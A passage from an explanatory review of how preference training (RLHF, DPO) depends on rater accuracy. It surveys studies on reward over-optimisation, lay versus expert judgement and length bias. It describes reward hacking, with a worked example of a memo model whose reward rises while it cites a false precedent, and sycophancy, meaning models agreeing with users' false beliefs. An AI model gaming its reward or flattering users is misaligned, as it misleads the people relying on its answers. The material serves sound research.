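| 1 | 1.05 | 7.4% | 59.8 | 64.7 |
| 2 | 4.34 | 84% | 10.8 | 69.4 |

Light training helps, because it mostly shifts the model from careless memos to sound ones. By the time β reaches 2, memos with the false precedent dominate. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. Nor could the developer foresee the problem from the correlation between reward and quality, which is 0.89 among the untrained model's memos, much higher than the correlation for prose in the earlier example.

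This is reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimising against imperfect copies of it. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and later fell. A KL penalty may keep a model from moving too far from its starting point, but it didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

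DPO and similar methods have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, similarly rose and then fell. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this pattern to define reward hacking. The reward must correlate with real quality among the starting model's answers, and optimising it must leave real quality lower than at the start. By this definition, the memo writer is hacking its reward at β = 1 and above.

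They recommend replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which increases much more when a rare answer becomes common. For the memo writer at β = 2, the KL divergence is 5.4, while the chi-squared divergence is about 705. In their experiments, which included RLHF, the new penalty generally prevented reward hacking better.

Some rewards allow heavier training than others before real quality starts to fall. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a stronger correlation with real quality allows a weaker penalty, and Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Legal advice probably has both a weaker correlation and fewer comparisons than everyday prose. If a developer uses the same strength of training for everything, the model's letters might therefore still be improving after its legal advice has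 begun to get worse. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared subjects. If it is right, heavier training would widen the gap between letters and legal advice by more than the difference in rater accuracy alone would suggest.

### Rewards for agreeing with the user

Shapira and colleagues developed the covariance result to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse the user's view even when it is wrong. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Light training then changes the share of agreeing answers by about

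β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the share of agreeing answers before training. If p is 30%, the difference in rewards is 0.5 and β is 0.5, training adds about five percentage points. If p is 2%, it adds only half a point. A model that is already sure of the facts has little sycophancy to amplify.

The difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers comes from raters' choices between them. Counting wins isn't enough to tell which kind has the higher average reward, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts each win probability into log-odds, which give lopsided results more weight. Suppose agreeing answers win 90% of the time in three quarters of these pairs and 0.1% of the time in the rest. They win 68% of all comparisons, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of the correcting answers.

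Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the request themselves, since they may believe any mistake it contains. They have not tested this, but it would apply when chatbot users vote on answers to their own questions.

To find out how often real rewards favour agreement, they took factual questions from existing tests and added a sign of the user's opinion, such as a wrong guess or a challenge to a correct answer. They generated 128 answers for each request, instructing the model to agree with the user in half and give the facts in the other half. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the requests.

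The rewards therefore favoured correction on most requests, and training on them should make a model more truthful on those requests. A second experiment supported this. The researchers sampled several answers to each request and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the requests where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT model it came from.

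The figure of 30–40% is less certain than the direction of the effect. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may also differ in tone, and the reward models may have been responding partly to that. The reward models were also small by current standards; the largest had about 7 billion parameters.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

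λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the old model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If every agreeing answer scored exactly 0.5 higher than every correcting one, λ would be 0.5, cancelling the advantage. If m₀ is larger than m₁, the reward already favours correction, so λ is zero and nothing changes. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, this one keeps the model closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

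They have not trained a model with the exact penalty, although they cite earlier work in which a cruder one reduced sycophancy. The penalty also requires the developer to know which of the users' beliefs are false. An answer key is enough to identify them for trivia questions, but it takes a lawyer to notice that a client has misread a contract. A penalty that relied on lay raters to spot that mistake would miss many of the cases it was meant to correct.

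## How well lay raters judge legal, medical and financial answers

The first premise of the prediction is that lay raters judge some kinds of work more accurately than others. To test this on professional work, researchers need both lay people and experts to judge the same answers. Several studies have done this in medicine, but few have in law or finance. Many other studies record only which advice lay people like or trust, so they can't show whether people preferred a chatbot's advice when it was worse.

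A reward model can average out much of the random error in raters' choices but not a bias they share, so the kind of error matters as well as the amount.

### Medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, come closest to measuring rater accuracy. They took 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether the information in each AI answer was accurate. For 44% of the answers, most of the physicians called the information debatable or wrong, and the researchers counted these answers as inaccurate. They counted the other 56% as accurate.

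They chose 30 accurate and 30 inaccurate AI answers from these and added 30 answers by doctors. In the main experiment, 96 lay participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Lay participants' ratings | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Found it trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
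| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood it (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Accurate AI answers scored a little higher than inaccurate ones on all four measures, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The first row gives a rough estimate of rater accuracy. Suppose a rater compares an accurate answer with an inaccurate one and chooses the one that seems valid, or picks at random if both or neither seem valid. With the percentages in that row, the rater would choose the accurate answer 54% of the time, close to the 53% assumed for lay raters on legal advice in the earlier worked example.

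This is evidence of noise, because participants could barely tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones but didn't prefer the inaccurate ones. They did prefer AI answers to doctors' answers. Length can't explain that preference, because all three groups of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words. Clarity may explain it better, since participants said they understood the AI answers more easily. The preference also wasn't clearly a mistake, because six other physicians who rated the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the doctors.

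The 54% estimate in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) may understate lay people's ability, since some of the "inaccurate" answers were only debatable. The study also used GPT-3, a very old model.

In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three physicians and three patients rated two answers to each of 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease, one from a book written mostly by specialists and the other from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The physicians rated the book's answers as more accurate, while the patients rated ChatGPT's as more accurate.

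If the physicians were right, the patients shared a bias. Apparent completeness may have caused it, since both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete, and completeness ratings correlated with accuracy ratings (0.76). But with three people in each group, one unusual rater could produce the difference. The physicians' preference was also weak enough that correcting for the number of tests might remove it.

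Other patients have rated chatbots much less favorably. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel rated replies to messages from people with cancer. When the messages concerned medical decisions, the panel rated the chatbot's replies as slightly trustworthy or worse 49% of the time, compared with 7% for physicians' replies. For general patient education, the panel trusted both about equally. These ratings measure trust, so they don't show that the panel was accurate, but they do show that patients don't uniformly favor AI answers.

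When one answer is much better than the other, people with less expertise may choose as well as experts do. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers in 70 cases of advice about medicines. The expert evaluation favoured the physician in all 70 cases, the advanced evaluation in 68 and the beginner evaluation in 69. The beginner category may still involve medical training, so this is only indirect evidence about lay raters, but it suggests that rater accuracy depends on the difference in quality between the answers as well as on the subject. The 54% figure comes from short, fluent answers by a single model, which is closer to what raters see in preference training.

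### Legal advice

In experiments reported in *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), lay people were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI than from a lawyer. The researchers wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real ones posted online. GPT-4o and a lawyer who specialised in the relevant field answered each question. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9.

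Fifty participants who didn't know the source rated the AI's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. In a second experiment, 78 new participants gave average ratings of 7.08 and 6.82. If the differences between participants follow a normal distribution, about 71% of the first group and 64% of the second rated the AI's advice higher on average. Another 50 participants, who knew the source of each answer, rated the two almost equally. In a third experiment, 110 people guessed the source of the unlabelled answers more accurately than chance.

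The first two experiments establish a shared preference, but willingness to act on advice doesn't show which advice was better. In one published example, a council had refused someone permission for a coloured metal fence and told them to install a basic timber one. GPT-4o cited two planning acts and advised them to comply. A lawyer answered that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain height requirements, although stricter rules may apply in places such as conservation areas. If the lawyer is right, a client who followed GPT-4o's advice could give up a fence they were entitled to build. A lay rater who doesn't know the rules can judge only how convincing each answer sounds.

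In another example, the question referred to section 5(1)(a) of a "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o accepted this name and explained what the supposed law prohibits. The lawyer worked out that the client probably meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and gave a different account of the offence. The lawyer also began by pointing out an ambiguity in the question, which may have made the answer seem less confident.

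These experiments are an imperfect guide to preference training because they compare a model with a person. In training, both answers usually come from models, so a general liking for the way models write would affect both about equally. A better guide would be whether lay raters can tell a model's sound advice from its unsound advice. Shekar and colleagues measured this for medicine, but there seems to be no equivalent study for law.

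### Financial advice

There is even less evidence on finance. In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) asked 64 participants to play an investor with three preferences, such as steady returns and regular dividends. Each participant discussed several companies with an AI adviser and then rated them as investments. A financial expert had already scored each company from 0 to 3 by how many of the preferences it met. The researchers judged the advice by how closely each participant's ranking matched the expert's.

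Some participants compared two adviser personalities, one extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other reserved and conscientious. They preferred the extroverted adviser, were more satisfied with it and felt more emotional trust in it, although it gave worse advice by the expert's standard.

This is better evidence of a shared bias than anything in the medical or legal studies, because the participants tended to prefer the same worse adviser. But it is one small laboratory study in which people played investors and had no money at stake. The expert's scores also measured whether a company suited the investor, which is much simpler to judge than what the company is worth.

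In a larger set of ratings, reported in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants by contrast rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures, though the differences were small. For overall quality, the effect size of 0.27 implies that a randomly chosen rating of expert advice would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of AI advice about 58% of the time.

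The participants also found advice from online communities easier to read than the AI's, but rated its source as less knowledgeable. So lay raters don't simply favor whatever is easiest to read. Their ratings are still impressions, and only checking the advice itself could show how often they were right.

No published study appears to compare how lay people and analysts judge the same company valuations. The claim that lay raters can't judge valuations therefore rests on reasoning about what they would need to know, with some supporting evidence from medicine.

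### Emotional support

Emotional support seems easy for anyone to judge, since it is meant to help an ordinary person feel better. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Users Cannot See*, using GPT-5.6's responses to Reddit posts in which people described their problems. The model answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

The researchers scored three behaviours. Soothing comforts the person, reframing offers another way to see the situation, and endorsing agrees with the person's own account of what happened or who is to blame. Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay raters looked for these behaviours in a sample of the responses, with about three lay ratings per response.

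| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found by both experts that the lay majority also found | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Cases ruled out by both experts that the lay majority also ruled out | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Agreement between individual lay raters | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between the two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

On the agreement scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The two rows use different statistics, so they are only roughly comparable.

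Both experts found endorsement in 30 cases, and the majority of lay raters missed it in 12 of them. The overall ratings didn't reflect endorsement either. The friend version endorsed more and reframed less than the therapist version, yet lay raters gave them average helpfulness scores of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

A reward model fitted to such ratings would learn little preference for either version. Lay raters in this study were noisy and often failed to notice endorsement, but they showed no clear bias towards it. Endorsement isn't always a fault, because sometimes the other person is to blame. The raters were also reading about strangers' problems, and people may respond differently when a chatbot agrees with them about their own.

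Individual lay raters barely agreed about endorsement, but their average score had an agreement of 0.41 with the experts' average. Two AI judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, did better, at 0.63 and 0.65. Replacing lay raters with AI judges could therefore weaken the first premise, at least for behaviours that a written guide can describe.

### Style, facts and unstable choices

The idea that crowdworkers reward style over facts comes largely from a 2023 paper by Gudibande and colleagues, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and crowdworkers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. In more targeted tests, the models improved little or not at all on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and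 that human raters could miss the difference, which is evidence that raters share a bias toward style.

In the same year, Xu and colleagues asked experts in seven fields to choose between long answers and explain their choices. The experts considered factors such as how fully an answer covered the question. A lay rater may struggle to judge this, because noticing an omission requires knowing what the answer should have included.

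More recent evidence suggests that many choices reflect only weak preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online participants to choose between pairs of AI answers and justify each choice. In a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, the participant called the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, "specific and accurate".

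Participants may have missed the swaps partly because they forgot which text was which, so this doesn't prove that their original choices were guesses. They agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, which is a more direct sign of noise. Two independent raters would agree about that often if each were right about two thirds of the time. The pairs came from the general conversations in HH-RLHF, so this much disagreement also occurs outside professional subjects.

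Wu also tested how such errors affect a reward model by reversing some of the labels in its training data. Reversing labels at random halved the average gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected answers once about 16% were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Most of the signal remained when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference in reward, but reversing the 30% with the smallest difference nearly destroyed it. A lay rater may well find it hard to choose between two valuations, so if raters shared a bias on such pairs, it could do more damage than the number of wrong labels suggests.

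Noisy labels can also bias a reward model. When Wu reversed half the labels at random, so that they carried no information, the smaller reward model's scores tended to rise with answer length. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the original labels. If lay raters only guess about valuations, the reward may therefore come to depend on something irrelevant, such as length, even if none of the raters cares about it.

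### How firmly experts agree

Lawyers often disagree with each other, which complicates the prediction's use of experts as the standard for lay raters. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Claude Opus 4.6 produced three versions of each of 30 commercial legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour, with instructions that set a different level of quality for each version. In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers preferred the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time. They agreed with the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time.

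Most of this disagreement looks like noise. If every lawyer had a 66.9% chance of choosing the intended version and erred independently, each would match the majority of the others about 65% of the time. The lawyers' combined judgements were also much more reliable than their individual ones. Rankings based on an average of 17 judgements for each pair of quality levels in a task had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match.

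But the better versions were usually longer, so a shared preference for longer answers would have looked like good judgement. To test for this, Yang and colleagues ran 300 more comparisons, rewriting the weaker version to reverse which answer was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Discounting all of that would lower the lawyers' overall accuracy from 67% to about 56%. This may understate their accuracy, because a legal answer that covers more exceptions is often both longer and better.

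In the earlier worked example, training with a perfect rater would improve a model's answers by 5 points. Raters who are right 67% of the time would improve them by about 2.5 points, those who are right 56% of the time by only 0.9, and lay raters, at the 54% estimated for medicine, by about 0.6. The accuracy rates come from different subjects and kinds of answer, so the comparison is rough. Still, the advantage of lawyers over lay raters could be large or almost nothing, depending on how much of the lawyers' preference for longer answers is justified.

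Experts in medicine can also share a bias. Shekar and colleagues had physicians rate answers from GPT-3 and from doctors, but only some of the physicians knew the source. Those who knew rated the AI's answers as significantly less accurate and less complete, while those who didn't know found no significant difference. The physicians who had originally sorted the AI answers into accurate and inaccurate also knew that an AI had written them. This may have made them too strict overall, but it is less likely to have changed which AI answers they thought were better.

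In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the evaluations at the three levels of experience agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (0.943 out of 1), but much less on which answers contained factual errors (0.486). The expert evaluation found errors in 39 of the chatbot's 70 answers, the beginner one in 32 and the advanced one in 23. Someone can therefore reliably choose the better answer without reliably spotting factual errors, provided the difference between the answers is large enough.

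Judging business proposals is closer to valuation, and experts seem to do it quite differently from one another. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry who had scored proposals on six qualities, including market size and competitive advantage. Without any adjustment, a small language model gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time, but only 2% of the time for another. After the researchers trained it on a few examples of each expert's scores, the highest match rate was still only 46%.

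When Lin and colleagues added the experts' written criteria to the information used to adjust the model, its score predictions became worse for seven experts and better for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't easily put into words. The criteria may instead have been rationalisations, since the experts supplied them after scoring the proposals. The model, with only 8 billion parameters, may also have been unable to apply the criteria well. It matched the experts more closely on qualities that depended directly on the proposal's text than on those that required outside knowledge or a judgement of value.

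Some disagreement between raters comes from ambiguity in the material. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Three trained coders, 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models followed the same written rules. Texts that divided the trained coders also tended to divide the crowdworkers and the models, which suggests that those texts were ambiguous. Recent models agreed with the trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, while the crowdworkers agreed with them substantially less. So ambiguity doesn't explain all of the crowdworkers' disagreement, some of which was probably due to inattention or a lack of training.

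The trained coders were the researchers themselves, and sorting texts by written rules is easier than judging legal advice. But the study found that clearer rules increased agreement among the coders and between the coders and capable models. Clearer instructions could also help with valuations. If they specify the growth rate and the discount rate, analysts can judge whether the calculation is sound without agreeing about the company's future.

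## Whether prose is easy to judge and has improved most

Prose should fit the prediction best, because any reader can form an opinion of it. But good prose involves both fluency and literary quality. Fluency here means correct grammar, clear sentences and a suitable tone, which most readers notice within a paragraph. Literary quality means originality, a distinctive voice and a structure that works over many pages, and trained writers and lay readers may disagree about it.

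Models became fluent early. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams compared models with writing students. The best commercial models matched or beat the students in fluency and coherence, but the students were still better at creativity and subtle humour.

### Lay and expert readers of the same passages

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 expert writers and 516 lay readers judge the same texts. Nearly all the experts had a master's degree in creative writing or were working towards one. The lay readers were college-educated people recruited online.

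The experts wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. In a second test, the AI passages came from 30 copies of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on the complete works of a different living author.

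The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models: better written | 27% | 57% |
| Ordinary models: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned models: better written | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned models: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The paper reports odds ratios, each of which divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is (p/(1 − p))². The experts' ratio of 0.13 for writing quality therefore means they preferred the human passage by nearly three to one, not eight to one as the ratio might suggest.

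Experts and lay readers clearly disagreed about the ordinary models. The experts agreed with each other moderately well on writing quality (0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the lay readers barely agreed (0.08). So lay readers as a group slightly favored AI prose, but their individual preferences varied widely.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons the same 28 experts and 131 lay readers gave for their choices. Lay readers tended to praise writing that "flows well" or is easy to follow. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and what the imagery contributed. In one pair, an expert praised a passage for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang. A lay reader had to reread that passage and chose the other, which used simpler language. Another lay reader complained about "unbearably long"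 sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences.

These results allow a rough estimate of rater accuracy. In the test of ordinary models, the majority of three experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs. If that majority is right, and lay readers are equally likely to choose the human passage whichever passage the experts preferred, a lay reader picks the better passage about 45% of the time. That is below the 50% expected from guessing and the 54% estimated earlier for medical answers.

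But in preference training both answers usually come from models. Readers did not directly compare the ordinary models with the fine-tuned ones, but the Bradley–Terry formula can estimate the result from how each did against human writers. By this estimate, experts would choose the fine-tuned passage about 79% of the time and lay readers about 63%. In the earlier worked example, raters who are right 63% of the time improve a model's answers by about 2 points, compared with 0.6 for those who are right 54% of the time. Lay raters may therefore be useful judges of two AI passages even if they undervalue human ones. The estimate assumes that readers' preferences fit the formula, and the difference in quality here was probably larger than in most training pairs.

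Fine-tuning on an author's books is SFT, so no rater's preferences guided it. It still reversed the experts' verdict, and the size of the improvement wasn't clearly related to how much an author had written. This suggests that GPT-4o's usual style had limited it more than a lack of ability had. An AI detector flagged 97% of the ordinary models' passages and 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages. Experts liked the ordinary models' passages less when their detection scores were higher, while lay readers didn't mind.

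None of this shows that preference training created the usual style. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) suggests that preference training may discourage conflict and transgression in stories, but treats this as a hypothesis, because older and newer models also differ in their data, design and prompting. In their experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues used models from 2024 and passages too short to test the structure of a whole story.

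### Other blind comparisons

Marco and colleagues collected five sets of ratings of AI and human stories, and for four of them reported how often readers preferred the AI text. Business students preferred it 58% of the time, literature students 23%, and two groups of literary experts 13% and 2%. But the human writing also became stronger across these groups, from film synopses by average writers for the business students to fiction from *The New Yorker* for the experts at 2%. The figures therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the quality of the human writing, which is why it matters to have experts and non-experts read the same pairs.

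Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, did well in a March 2026 *New York Times* quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson. The quiz paired five short passages by well-known authors with the model's own versions. According to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, the model's version won 50% of the votes against Cormac McCarthy, 49% against Ursula K. Le Guin, 44% against Hilary Mantel, 48% against Elizabeth Bishop and 65% against Carl Sagan's science writing. Without the Sagan pair, the human authors would have had a slight lead.

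SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine* reports an overall 54% for the AI among more than 86,000 people. The five percentages average only 51%, so the 54% may be the share of people who usually chose the AI, or it may come from votes counted at a different date. FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026) notes that such short passages don't need sustained coherence, and suggests that longer ones would probably favour human writers.

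In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the newsletter writer Max Read argues that people in these tests choose whichever text they think a human wrote, and often guess wrong. He cites a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which people correctly identified the source of poems only 46.6% of the time. If Read is right, blind comparisons partly measure beliefs about how AI writes. Read also says people consistently prefer text labelled as human. But in *Know Your Author* (2026), labelling short stories as human or AI made no reliable difference to readers' ratings, so this preference may be weaker than he thinks.

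### What reward models learn about writing

Even accurate raters would not be enough if the reward model did not capture their preferences. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), ByteDance researchers assembled 1,800 pairs of creative texts with similar grammar, factual accuracy and length. Trained annotators had preferred one text in each pair for its creativity, style or emotional effect. Four standard reward models, which give each text a single score, picked the preferred text only 52.7% of the time on average. Such models reach about 95% on a benchmark that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions.

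The exact average is doubtful because Nvidia built one of the four models for mathematics, and the published table gives that model the same English results as another model in seven of the eight genres, probably by mistake. Leaving out the mathematics model and the other model's English results raises the average only to about 55%, so the conclusion holds. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing averaged higher, at about 65%, and the best reached 81.8% in English. The annotators' preferences were therefore consistent enough to predict, but the standard models mostly failed to do so.

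Reward models can get better at judging stories when trained on people's preferences about stories. In *LitBench* (2025), models trained on Reddit users' preferences beat the best AI judge without that training, which agreed with the users 73% of the time. On new AI-written stories, however, the reward model tested disagreed with human readers 40% of the time.

### Longer answers, lists and headings

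Length is much easier for a reward model to detect than originality. In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) applied RLHF to a 7-billion-parameter model, using three sets of preferences. The average length of answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions and from 59 to 94 in conversations.

To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Length explained about 70–90% of the increase for general questions and conversations, and about 40% for technical questions. Training models with a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the SFT model, according to AI judges imitating human annotators.

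Raters had only a mild preference for longer answers at first. On general questions, where answers more than doubled in length, they had chosen the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. The reward models had learned little from most pairs and relied heavily on the easy ones, where raters usually preferred the longer answer. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong one in the reward, which training amplifies further.

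Developers of automatic comparisons have since added corrections for length. AlpacaEval and WildBench both have one, as Lambert notes. Arena-Hard-v2 includes length in the Bradley–Terry formula, which one can write in simplified form as

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + c × (length of A − length of B))

Here s is a model's strength and c measures how much the judge favours length. Comparing two models' values of s estimates which would win if their answers were equally long.

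Length still affected scores in 2026. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports that a small model trained with a new form of length control scored 20.4 on difficult requests, but 17.3 after the correction. A version trained without length control wrote much longer answers and had a corrected score of 16.6, so the extra length brought no clear benefit.

Other researchers try to remove the bias from the reward model itself. The methods in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) both reduced it.

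There is less evidence on lists and headings, but correcting for length doesn't seem to remove them. The Tülu 3 answer with numbered points and bold headings, described earlier, came from a version of DPO that corrected for length. Lambert suggests that longer answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to people judging them quickly, and lists may have the same effect. But raters don't always prefer longer answers. Lambert says people generally attribute Llama 3's high scores on Arena to its personality, which was more succinct and clever than that of other models at the time.

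### Less variety between answers

Raters may also make models more repetitive by favouring familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and found it in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that annotators tend to favour answers that are more probable under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

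The RLHF solution shows what follows. Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality q(y) plus a small bonus for familiarity, a × log π₀(y), where π₀(y) is its probability before training. The new probability is then proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + aβ) × e^(βq(y))

where β is again the strength of training. If all the answers are equally good, training raises each old probability to the power 1 + aβ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model asked to name a character chooses Elias 20% of the time and each of ten other names 8% of the time. With aβ equal to 2, Elias rises to 61%, even though it is no better than the other names.

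Elias is a common name in AI fiction, but raters' preferences may not be the cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring pattern involving Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, so a model could learn such a pattern by imitation.

Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces variety most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. For 40–79% of the questions in one test, the trained models' repeated answers all had essentially the same meaning. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work that found large losses of variety during SFT, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT can increase or reduce variety,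 depending on the model and the data.

Preference training may also reduce originality. Marco and colleagues cite the Creativity Index of Ximing Lu and colleagues, which measures how little of a text can be pieced together from snippets found on the web. Professional authors scored 66.2% higher than language models, and alignment methods such as RLHF lowered the models' scores by about 30%.

Some of the variety that models lose may not be worth keeping, since a base model's answers vary partly because many of them are bad. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only answers that met a quality standard, and found a greater variety of meanings after post-training than in base models. In creative writing, preference training also increased the variety of words and sentence structures.

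Developers can also train for variety directly. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was rare but good and the rejected one was common but poor. Its stories were 74.6% more diverse, and it won about as many comparisons as a model trained in the usual way.

### Two explanations for uniform prose

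Many readers complain that AI prose sounds the same. One explanation is that preference training succeeded in producing the writing it rewards. A rater who reads one story about a character called Elias can enjoy it without knowing that the model has written many more. Read makes the related point that developers optimise AI writing to win side-by-side tests.

Evidence from story-writing supports this explanation. In a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, AI assistance raised readers' ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to each other. Lanchantin and colleagues' result also supports it, because a large increase in variety made little difference to how often the model won. If this is the whole explanation, lay raters judged each passage well enough, but the developers also needed to ask them about collections of passages.

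The other explanation is that lay raters were never very good at judging literary quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts also compared one pair at a time, so repetition within the experiment can't explain why they disliked the ordinary models' prose. They may have been tired of AI prose from reading it elsewhere, which would explain why they disliked the passages that a detector scored as most machine-like. But measured features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for only 16.4% of the relationship between the detector's scores and the experts' preferences.

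Researchers could separate the two explanations by having lay readers rate a story by a model, then rate it again after reading fifty more by the same model. If their ratings fell towards the experts', repetition would be the main problem. If lay readers still liked the story and experts didn't, the disagreement would be about literary quality itself.

Until someone runs such a test, the first explanation seems more plausible for letters and other everyday prose, where readers mostly want fluency. The second probably matters more for fiction. The prediction therefore fits everyday prose better than prose in general, and there may be little left to gain there, since most current models already write fluent letters. Their stories probably still vary a good deal in literary quality, but lay raters and standard reward models are less reliable guides to it.

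## Confident, agreeable and well-referenced answers that are wrong

Readers can tell whether they enjoyed a short story, but a client often can't check the substance of legal advice and has to rely on signs such as a confident tone, agreement with what the client already thought, or a list of references. If raters reward those signs, preference training could make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Raters do seem to like confidence and, to a lesser extent, agreement. But the best-known experiment on whether training on these preferences produces misleading answers had serious flaws, and newer studies trace some of the same faults in answers to training without raters.

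### Raters and confident answers

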